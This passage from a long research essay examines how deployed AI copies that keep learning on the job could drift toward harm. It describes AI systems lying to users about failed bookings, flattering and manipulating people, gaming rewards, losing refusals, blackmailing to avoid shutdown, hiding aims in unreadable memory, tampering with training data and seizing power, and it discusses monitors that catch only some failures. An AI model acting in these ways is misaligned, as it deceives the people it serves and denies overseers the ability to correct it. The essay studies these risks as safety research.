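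Six premises are a lot to satisfy at once. Let $P_k$ be the probability that premise $k$ holds if all the earlier ones do. The probability that all six hold is then

$$P = P_1 \times P_2 \times P_3 \times P_4 \times P_5 \times P_6.$$

If each factor were 70%, the result would be about 12%; if each were 90%, it would be about 53%. These figures are illustrations, and nobody knows the real values. Guessing each probability separately and multiplying the guesses would be a mistake, because the premises share causes. For example, a government short of money is more likely to buy the assistant, skimp on checks and dismiss the staff who could take over from it. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that don't need all six premises.

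### Four kinds of catastrophe

The benefits office is an example of **scattered errors that add up**. Each copy only has to repeat whatever improved last week's figures. It doesn't need a long-term aim, meaning one that extends beyond its current task and gives it a reason to act now for a later result. Clarke imagines an AI police service that tries to minimise the number of complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless.

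**All the copies can fail at once.** Suppose the 300 copies share a pool of lessons, and one copy adds the rule that an identity number in the wrong format is a sign of fraud. The rule works well for a year. Then, on 1 April, the government introduces a new format, and all 300 offices stop paying that morning. Everyone notices the harm immediately, though nobody had noticed the faulty rule. So this kind of catastrophe doesn't require slow or hidden harm, or long-term aims.

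Copies without long-term aims have no reason beyond their current task to resist correction, so if their errors cannot be undone, the main reason must be the society around them. When the payments stop on 1 April, offices that still have enough caseworkers can pay people by hand and correct the rule within a week. But if the same faulty rule also stops the banks, the pharmacies and the food supply, and nobody remembers how to run these without the assistant, people may die before anyone finds the cause. Scattered errors can also do great damage, but they are unlikely to become a catastrophe while people can still switch the copies off and do the work themselves.

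Dependence is deep enough for a catastrophe when institutions can't do without the copies and can't find and fix the fault while the copies keep running. Needing the copies would not be enough to make the harm permanent. A country that can't do without electricity, for example, can still repair a faulty power station. Catastrophe involves deep dependence even when a copy controls weapons and a single error could do irreversible damage, because a government that lets a copy fire weapons without human approval already depends on it very deeply.

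**Harmful aims that spread.** Redwood Research's example is an AI that dislikes some aspect of how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it only replaces some meaningless filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally, though, it writes about this treatment in a memory that people can't read, so that future copies will care about it more. Eventually the copies might care enough to try to take power over the company, for instance by secretly tampering with the data used to train future models.

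Long-term aims give a copy a reason to pass them on. The trick with the bank statements could also spread through a shared pool of lessons, but no copy would be trying to spread it or hide it from the people who maintain the pool. Redwood Research therefore expects long-term aims that involve gaining influence to be especially likely to spread, and considers many of them dangerous. In 2025 it called the risk speculative because nobody had seen a clear example. In 2026, however, about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised rule-breaking on a secret message board, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

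Copies that share a harmful aim may be too weak to act on it, or may be waiting. In **a deliberate seizure of power**, they carry out a plan to gain control and keep it. The benefits copies might, for example, give excellent service to politicians who support them and quietly delay the work of officials who want to replace them. Copies can start before society depends on them, because they can work to create that dependence. A rollback also becomes harder, since copies that want to keep their aims have a reason to prevent it.

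### Three published stories

*A continual learning misalignment story* (2026) deals most directly with learning on the job. Its author wrote it in a day and warns that it is not an accurate forecast and leaves out many important considerations. In the story, researchers at the leading AI company start working in January 2027 on a method that lets a model grade its own reasoning and then change its weights to improve. Early versions sometimes behave strangely. One proves a conjecture, ignores the instruction to write up the result and moves on to harder conjectures. Another, assigned to allocate computing power, asks for more control over it and tries to shut down other people's computing jobs.

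By mid-2028, the company uses the method widely for its own work. Combining the skills of different copies works badly, so employees and teams generally have their own specialised AI. In 2029, the copies learn to merge their skills efficiently. By July, their work is so advanced that only other copies of the same AIs can monitor it, and these are biased towards helping their own kind. The AIs' earlier drive not to behave badly has turned into something closer to "don't do anything that will upset the humans right away".

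In 2030, the AIs persuade the company to release them to the public. They then make themselves indispensable to politicians, curing one politician's dog and helping save another's marriage. Most politicians soon spend at least three hours a day consulting them, and governments eventually hand control of their weapons to the AIs.

The company in this story does check its copies. At first it rolls back those that misbehave, and later its staff read samples of the reasoning behind the grades, which mostly looks sensible. The checks fail because the AIs get better at grading themselves in ways that don't alarm anyone. These copies also go wrong inside the company before they spread through society, whereas those in the benefits office were already in use across the country when they went wrong.

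*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a broader scenario in two parts. The first part starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure, such as preventing crime versus reducing the number of reported crimes. Machine learning widens this gap because it is so good at improving whatever is measured. For a while, people notice when a measure stops tracking what they care about, and they replace it. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to do this by reasoning, so they leave this to trial and error too. People do get richer for a time, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

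In part two, trial and error produces AI systems that seek influence. These systems score well in training because doing good work helps them gain influence. They remain useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Then they have more to gain by pursuing influence in the chaos than by cooperating. Christiano doesn't know how common such systems would be. He also worries that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into acting.

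Christiano's argument doesn't depend on learning after release. The trial and error could happen in training, or engineers could do it by repeatedly redesigning an automated company. His story relies much more on the difficulty of turning back. Even in part one, the quieter part, the AI systems eventually work against large attempts to fix the problem, whereas the benefits copies only find another document to ask for.

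*AI 2027* (2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company that does not release its Agent-2 model. The model "never finishes learning" because the company updates the weights every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. The training tasks include video games, coding and research problems. All the copies share the updates, so they don't diverge from one another.

In September 2027, Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then goes through a huge amount of further training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. The training can reliably reward honesty only where someone can check the answer, so Agent-4 learns to care about succeeding and treats nearly everything else as an annoying constraint. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 help grade it, but Agent-3 can't keep up, and Agent-4's goals gradually change as the training continues. The individual copies don't mind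 being shut down, but the collective of 300,000 tries to preserve itself and gain influence.

In this story, the company gets a warning when testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some of their safety research, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to sabotage it. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, which is still available. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down and people most likely stay in control.

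None of these stories follows thousands of customers' copies that each learn separately and go wrong without a plan. All three include systems that seek influence, and they rely on the six premises to different degrees:

| Premise | *A continual learning misalignment story* | *What failure looks like* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies at work | Yes, first inside the company and then in public | Many AI systems, not necessarily copies of one model | Yes, inside the company |
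| Each copy keeps learning | Yes, and the copies later merge their skills | Not required | One shared model keeps learning |
| Experience pushes some towards harm | Yes | Yes, through trial and error in training or redesign | Yes, through continued training |
| Nobody checks copies individually | No, checks exist but fail | Not required; the systems outgrow human checks | No, checks find warning signs |
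| Harm is slow, scattered or looks like success | Yes | Yes in part one, but part two ends suddenly | Yes until the warning signs appear |
| Reversal costs too much | Yes, because governments depend on the AIs | Yes | Yes if the company races on, for fear of its rival |

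## Why would experience make a copy behave worse?

Most of what a copy learns at work should make it better at that work, so the scenario's third premise, that experience pushes some copies towards harm, needs a cause. Researchers have suggested five: the job may reward the wrong thing, users may wear down the copy's refusals, new learning may overwrite safety training, a narrow lesson may spread to unrelated behaviour, and a copy that reflects on its values may reorganise them. Good experiments support some of these, while others still rest mostly on arguments.

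### The job rewards the wrong thing

Before release, a developer chooses what a model trains on and can remove tasks that teach bad habits, but a deployed copy learns from whatever work its customer gives it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats this as an extra phase of training whose only aim is to do well at the job. It compares copies with people who bill by the hour and with workers in other jobs. Salespeople often get better at manipulating others, and writers whose pay depends on engagement may drift towards whatever grabs attention. The essay claims that several jobs, though not necessarily all, would probably teach bad habits. It also cites research in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

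In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is rewarded for user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more of the responses that earned a thumbs-up and fewer of those that earned a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the updated model.

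Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harm in all four settings. In one, it had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the other settings, it encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

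At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, but Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% did. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged their worst ideas, and it gave everyone else sensible advice. When the researchers had a model from a similar run write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

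The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training was more effective, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying only to put more effort into steering people away from booking.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. It therefore shows that a model can find this tendency in users if it exists, but not how many real people have it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one setting, in which users follow harmful advice and then have a good time, is unrealistic. However, all the simulated users shared a single model, and the researchers expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separately trained one, as in a fleet of separately learning copies.

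OpenAI saw a milder version of the problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update did well on the standard tests, and people in a small trial liked it. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

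OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This was a version update rather than continual learning, and OpenAI changed too many things at once to know how much the users' ratings contributed. Still, it is good evidence that users' approval can change a model in ways nobody at the company wanted.

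The best reply is that whoever sets a reward can also fix it, as Cursor did when its coding model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. But Cursor had only one reward to watch. In a fleet, each customer may reward something different, and many won't realise they are setting a reward. The managers of the benefits offices, for instance, thought they were just sending out the week's figures.

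### Users wear down its refusals

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article, an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot refuses some requests for code that could break into a computer. Some users push back, saying they are security professionals who need the code to test a system, and usually this is true. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies its users, it learns that people who push back are mostly legitimate. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

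CodeBot has learned something true about its users. The trouble is that their satisfaction leaves out the people who might get hurt. Suppose that a share $p$ of those who push back have bad intentions, that helping an honest user does an amount of good $B$, and that helping a dishonest one does an amount of harm $H$. Refusing is the better policy when

$$pH > (1-p)B.$$

If 2% of users who ask for a piece of code are dishonest, CodeBot should refuse whenever the harm from helping a dishonest user is more than 49 times the benefit of helping an honest one. That could easily be true of code that can shut down a hospital. But the ratings don't include the harm, $H$, because the hospital doesn't give a rating and the criminal is as pleased as everyone else, so saying yes looks right every time.

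Misuse of CodeBot may also become more dangerous. The article describes it learning about security weaknesses from researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It could then become both better at helping a dishonest user and more willing to do so.

The article argues for all this without measuring it, but there is some related evidence. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's safeguards can already weaken enough within a single conversation for users to get around them. A copy that learns might carry that weakness into the next conversation.

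However, many refusals are mistakes, and a copy that makes fewer of them has improved. A security company would be right to want its assistant to stop arguing with staff. Ideally the copy would learn a narrow rule, such as helping people whose identity the company has checked, rather than the broad rule that anyone who insists is probably fine. If only staff use the copy, both rules fit its experience equally well. The rules lead to different behavior only when a stranger gets access, and even then the copy may never find out what the stranger did with its help.

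### New learning overwrites safety training

A copy could also become less safe without anyone pushing back or rewarding bad behaviour. Refusing a dangerous request and drafting a letter to a patient depend on the same weights, so catastrophic forgetting can damage safety training as well as factual knowledge. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article, there is no firewall between the weights for safety and those for skill. A hospital's copy might lose some of its caution while learning billing codes.

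*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which extra training made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. This happened even with small amounts of harmless data, and even with LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged. These were single training runs rather than months of gradual learning, but months of learning would give a copy many more chances to forget its safety training.

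None of this affects a copy that learns only by taking notes, as most of today's products do. If a copy's weights do change, its developer can keep repeating the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving such a copy a little of this training every day before it resumes work.

Repeating safety examples probably works better against forgetting than against bad rewards. In the booking experiment, the safety examples had to compete with a thumbs-up for every successful lie. A copy that is learning billing codes gets no reward for dropping its caution, so its rewards don't counteract the safety examples.

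### Narrow lessons spread

A bad habit sometimes spreads beyond the task where the copy learned it, which makes it matter more. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the answer contained a security hole without any warning. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

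It also began to say that AIs should enslave humans, praise Nazi ideology and give violent advice in response to harmless questions. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the researchers repeated the training with the newer GPT-4.1, the share rose to about 50%. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

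Models given similar training on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. So the insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect. Betley and colleagues think it depends on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. An assistant that hides security holes in a user's program seems malicious, and the model may learn to be that sort of assistant everywhere.

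Later work on these models' internal activity supports this idea. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in that activity that seem to represent a kind of character. Harmful training made 27.7% of a model's answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when the researchers removed those directions throughout training. Adding the directions to a model that hadn't had the harmful training also made it misaligned. The harmful training therefore seems to bring out a character that the model already contained.

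The damage also varies from question to question, and is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions before the harmful training, and used these recordings to predict how well aligned the model's answer to each question would be afterwards.

How strongly the effect appears varies enormously between models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If a model showed some behaviour at a rate $r$ before the training and $r'$ after it, its score for that behaviour was

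$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging and doesn't fit well with the jump Betley and colleagues saw from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. But Qwen3.8's near-zero score may be a quirk of the experiment, because the training method left much of the model's unusual design untouched. Ministral's score, the highest, may be too high, because the model also got worse at ordinary tasks and some of its bad answers may just be incompetent. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset.

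The usual test can also miss some of the damage. Most earlier studies relied on a small set of general questions like those of Betley and colleagues. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave no misaligned answers to eight of these questions on average, but their discrimination score was 0.18.

The strongest reason to doubt that this would happen to a copy at work is that few jobs supply thousands of examples of sabotage. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models' scores stayed close to zero, so ordinary work done properly doesn't seem to cause the effect. The worrying jobs are those that already teach bad conduct. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models to reward hack, so a copy that handles benefits claims and learns to wear applicants down might also learn something broader about what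 sort of assistant it is.

A sillier habit spread through OpenAI's commercial models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward that taught the model to be playful and nerdy also tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, which nobody had intended.

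The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, making them nearly 80 times as frequent there as in other responses. The remaining third appeared in conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. During training, mentions of goblins grew by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only with it.

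Some of the model's own answers then became training material, which strengthened its habit of mentioning goblins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the mentions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the goblins and emergent misalignment as two examples of the same failure, in which training one tendency changes another that seems unrelated. Both cases come from deliberate training by developers or researchers, not from copies learning on the job, but they do show that it isn't enough to check whether what a copy learned suits the task it was learning to do. Such changes can also be harder to detect than the goblins, which were easy to find by searching for "goblin" once someone thought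 of it, because no single word would reveal that a copy had become a little less willing to admit its mistakes.

### Reflection reorganises values

In the fifth mechanism, an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls this value systematisation. The case for it rests on argument, not direct evidence. Ngo's example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and ends up caring mainly about maximising welfare. This process can produce admirable values, such as concern for animals, but it can also produce monstrous ones, since someone who cares only about ending suffering might conclude that it would be best to kill everyone.

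A hospital's copy could go through a small version of this. It starts out trying to protect patients' privacy, follow their wishes and help them recover. Sometimes these aims conflict, as when a patient's sister wants to see the file and could probably help, but the patient hasn't agreed. After enough such cases, the copy concludes that privacy and consent only mattered because they help patients recover, so it sends a file without the patient's consent. No one rewarded it for sending files, and each step seemed reasonable.

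According to the essay, conflicts like this are one of several things likely to prompt reflection. A copy may face a situation its instructions never covered and have to work out what people would want. It may change its mind about something basic, such as what consciousness is, and then have to reconsider the values that depended on its old view. Developers may also ask for reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them.

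Until recently, none of this mattered much after a conversation ended, because a frozen model that reasoned its way into a strange philosophy kept no trace of it. A copy with a memory can save its conclusion and start from it next time. If it shares that memory, other copies may start from it too.

A new belief can change a copy's behaviour even if its values stay the same. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out where meat comes from. An AI might save the conclusion that "people" includes some AIs. Its rule against harming people would be unchanged, but it might now object when a company wants to delete an old copy.

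The article's evidence is weak, as its author acknowledges. It cites chatbots that call themselves "Nova" and say they want to survive, and long conversations between models that reportedly ended in plans for a revolution. The author had not studied these reports closely or tried to reproduce the behavior.

There is also the simple objection that a copy can think hard about how to do its job without asking whether the job is worth doing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* replies that planning often involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. The paper expresses less confidence that this habit would extend to the agent's highest goals, and it reports that several other researchers disagree.

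The objection seems strong for a law firm's assistant, because when two of its aims conflict, a partner can settle which comes first with a one-line note. The argument is more persuasive for an agent that works alone for months on problems no one has faced before, because it may have nobody to ask.

### Does character training hold?

Each of these mechanisms works against whatever the developer trained into the released model. Developers increasingly use character training to give a model stable values that it can apply in new situations, as well as correct answers to familiar ones. If this works well, a copy might spend years in a badly designed job and still behave decently, as many lawyers do even though billing by the hour rewards them for working slowly.

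*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed grounds for optimism. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests based on fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. Training it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing only reduced this to 15%. When the examples also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples.

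The researchers also tried a very different kind of training, in which the model practised advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. The users faced the temptation instead of the model, and the model had no tools to misuse. This training worked equally well on the blackmail tests with a small fraction of the data, and it improved results on a broader set of safety tests more than training on the near-identical dilemmas did.

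Kutasov and colleagues also found that not all such training generalises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in their tests, because Anthropic had trained it on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations unlike those. The better results depended on carefully prepared training data, which a copy doesn't get from everyday experience. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour went from about 1% back up to 19%.

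How a copy behaves as it keeps learning also depends on whether its good character survives later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that good character survived further reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it also encouraged good character.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a harder test. The researchers devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the earlier training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning, and any large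 amount of it might offer some protection.

The model still learned to give bad medical advice. Its score on a test of health questions fell by 0.31, almost as much as the other model's 0.35. So the earlier training did much more to stop the bad lesson from spreading than to stop the model from learning it.

The same researchers found that good behaviour can spread too. In another version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating at coding tasks. But the benefit depended on rewarding good traits. When the researchers used conversations from many fields and rewarded general helpfulness instead, as most customers will, they saw no significant improvement on the safety and health tests they checked.

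Character training therefore looks more promising against emergent misalignment than against the effects of a job that rewards the wrong behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to reduce reward hacking where the training tasks encourage it. A copy that handles benefits claims might have an excellent character, with no cruelty or desire to seize power, and still learn that asking for one more bank statement improves the week's figures.

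## What have experiments on self-updating agents found?

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have let AI agents learn from their work and then tested their safety. The agents usually became less safe, even when all the work was harmless. The effect ranges from rises of about two points in unsafe behaviour to a 45-point drop in how often an agent refused harmful requests. The most lopsided result comes from tests that the researchers selected to show a difference.

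### Lessons from harmless work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found the 45-point drop in refusals in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarized its attempts as reusable strategies, while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them.

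The share of requests for which the agent produced the harmful program rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced the program.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the same effect in seven models. Their agents did only harmless tasks, either on realistic websites such as shops and forums or in a simulated home, and stored what they learned as text. The agents then faced harmful tasks, such as setting up a fake identity online or doing something at home that could start a fire. At each step, they could look up the three most relevant lessons. In one version of the experiment, the store of lessons stayed fixed during the safety tests. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each agent carried out, before and after it had the lessons:

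| Model | Browser test (100 tasks) | Wider web test (657 tasks) | Household test (269 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
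| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 figures went up. Zhao and colleagues report increases of up to 48.6% relative to the starting rate, but none exceeds 14 percentage points. Some are small enough to be due to chance. On the wider web test, for example, the two smallest models got worse by less than two percentage points. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why every model got worse on every test.

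Long prompts can make a model perform worse whatever they contain, so the researchers also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the experiment where the agents kept learning, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks at the start, 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with its lessons, so the content of the lessons seems to matter. According to Zhao and colleagues, the agents learned from the lessons how to complete tasks but not when to stop.

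Part of the rise in unsafe responses came from better formatting rather than less caution. Human reviewers read the cases in which the lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household test, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the lessons helped the agent put its answer in the right format. Before that, a formatting mistake had stopped the agent from finishing the task. The agents still do more harm as a result, but a developer who saw only the totals would overestimate how much caution they had lost.

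### Good ratings for the wrong thing

An agent can also learn to please people in ways that hurt them. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short work histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing an agent's past actions and the ratings it had received. They gave these histories, followed by a new request, to seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, a customer-service agent that had learned to associate refunds with good ratings offered a refund to someone who hadn't asked for one. In another, a medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and advised them to breathe deeply.

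On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, but none ever did so without the histories. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, although both were among the most capable models of the time.

The researchers wrote a tempting shortcut into each history, so the 71.8% measures how a model responds to a misleading record and is little evidence of how often real work would produce one. Shao and colleagues also ran a more natural version, in which an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behavior was steady until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. During the previous ten rounds, it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

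This closely resembles the imaginary benefits office, where a copy learned from one lucky month to ask for more proof of income. The experiment was a single run with ten questions, so it shows that one rewarded mistake can be enough, but not that one usually is.

### Does the decline continue?

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes a calculation like the earlier one about Cursor's updates, but with a more alarming result. An agent that loses 1% of its safety with each generation would lose about 40% after 50 generations.

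Zhao and colleagues let agents keep adding lessons as they worked, and tested the agents at regular intervals. Unsafe behaviour rose early and then levelled off. All seven models remained less safe than they were at the start, though none collapsed. The arithmetic is right, but these measurements don't fit its assumption that every generation does as much damage as the last.

In the longest run, Qwen3-32B learned from more than 800 harmless web tasks, and the share of unsafe responses rose from about 52% to about 55%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continuing decline. If the agent had lost 1% of its remaining safety with every task, though, its share of safe responses would have fallen from 48% to

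$$48\% \times 0.99^{800}\approx 0.015\%.$$

Instead it fell to about 45%. This suggests that harm from stored lessons doesn't necessarily compound, though it doesn't refute the survey, because a single task is a much smaller step than a generation.

One likely reason for the plateau is that these agents look up only a few lessons at a time. Once enough stored lessons favour action, adding more doesn't change much of what the agent reads. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved less safely when it could look up more lessons at once, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, the plateau depends on the design of the memory, and an agent that reread all its notes before each task might keep getting worse.

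It might also not apply to learning that changes a model's weights. Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps on problems the models invented themselves. They tested the models' safety every ten steps, and it tended to fall throughout training.

The survey also cites *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that safety can seem stable and then collapse. The paper's main test of a single agent examined a good habit rather than safety in the usual sense. The agent could solve mathematics problems with a programming tool or save money by reasoning without it. The researchers gave it batches of easy problems, on which the tool was rarely worth the cost, and tested it on hard problems after each batch.

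Over five rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters reduced its use of the tool from 45.2% to 24.8% of hard problems, and its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 50.3%. A version with extra training to use the tool declined more. Its tool use fell from 57.3% to 17.2% and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to train in good habits before release. However, accuracy declined unevenly and did not collapse. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 32.5% to 19.7% in two rounds, then recovered to 25.5%.

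### Comparing an agent with an unchanged twin

To separate the effects of learning from chance variation, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with one that ran on the same model but never updated itself. Both worked as personal assistants to a fictional person whose emails, calendar, bank details and health records filled 89 files.

The learning agent first handled five ordinary tasks and got feedback on how well it completed them. It could then rewrite one part of itself: its operating instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools and skills. Its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then turned learning off and gave both agents five more tasks, all of which an agent could complete safely.

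The failures typically came from lessons that were useful in one setting and wrong in another. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Other agents took a demand for speed as permission to act without asking for confirmation.

Das and colleagues ran 48 such series on each of three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The learning agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9%), and their twins failed none.

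The twins passed every test because of how the tests were chosen. The researchers wanted clear examples of harm caused by learning, so they began with tests that the unchanged agent passed. A program then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the learning agent failed and its twin passed. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the 43.9% doesn't measure how often a learning agent would fail in ordinary use.

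A fairer comparison includes all 3,435 test versions that the program tried. The learning agents failed 1,105 of them (32%), while the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Both failed on 591 tests, which account for more than half of the learning agents' failures. Only the learning agent failed on another 514. The learning agent was safer on 242 tests, where only the unchanged agent failed.

Even this comparison probably makes learning look worse than it is, because the program was still steering towards tests that only the learning agent would fail. Many of the 3,435 tests were rewrites of one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. The eight-percentage-point gap is still the best available estimate from paired agents, and it is much smaller than the gap between 43.9% and zero.

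The learning agents also completed more of the 720 final tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for their twins, so a company comparing the two on completed tasks would choose the agent that learns. The learning agents did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and update type. The exception was Kimi K2.5 with self-made tools, which completed fewer tasks because its new tools were of little use beyond the tasks it had learned from.

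Agents that rewrote their tools and skills failed 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for agents that rewrote their operating instructions and 37.1% for those that rewrote their memory. The gap between models was larger, with Kimi K2.5 failing 60.8% of the tests and GPT 5.6 Luna failing 30.0%. Kimi K2.5 also graded every model's answers, including its own, though the researchers checked the accuracy of its grading.

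Das and colleagues then tried to catch the failures by monitoring the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 writes before it answers. Their monitor looks for risks that the agent identifies or introduces but never resolves, such as an unsupported claim that goes into the final plan. On 192 unseen examples, it caught 56 of the 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of the 113 harmless ones.

That result is promising, but harmful answers made up 41% of those examples. If only 10 in 1,000 of an assistant's answers were harmful, the monitor would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 96 harmless ones, so people would soon get used to false alarms. It also caught only 54.8% of the failures that involved tools the agent had made itself, compared with about 90% of the rest. An agent can reason sensibly about using a tool even when the tool itself is faulty.

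### Weights, tools and workflows

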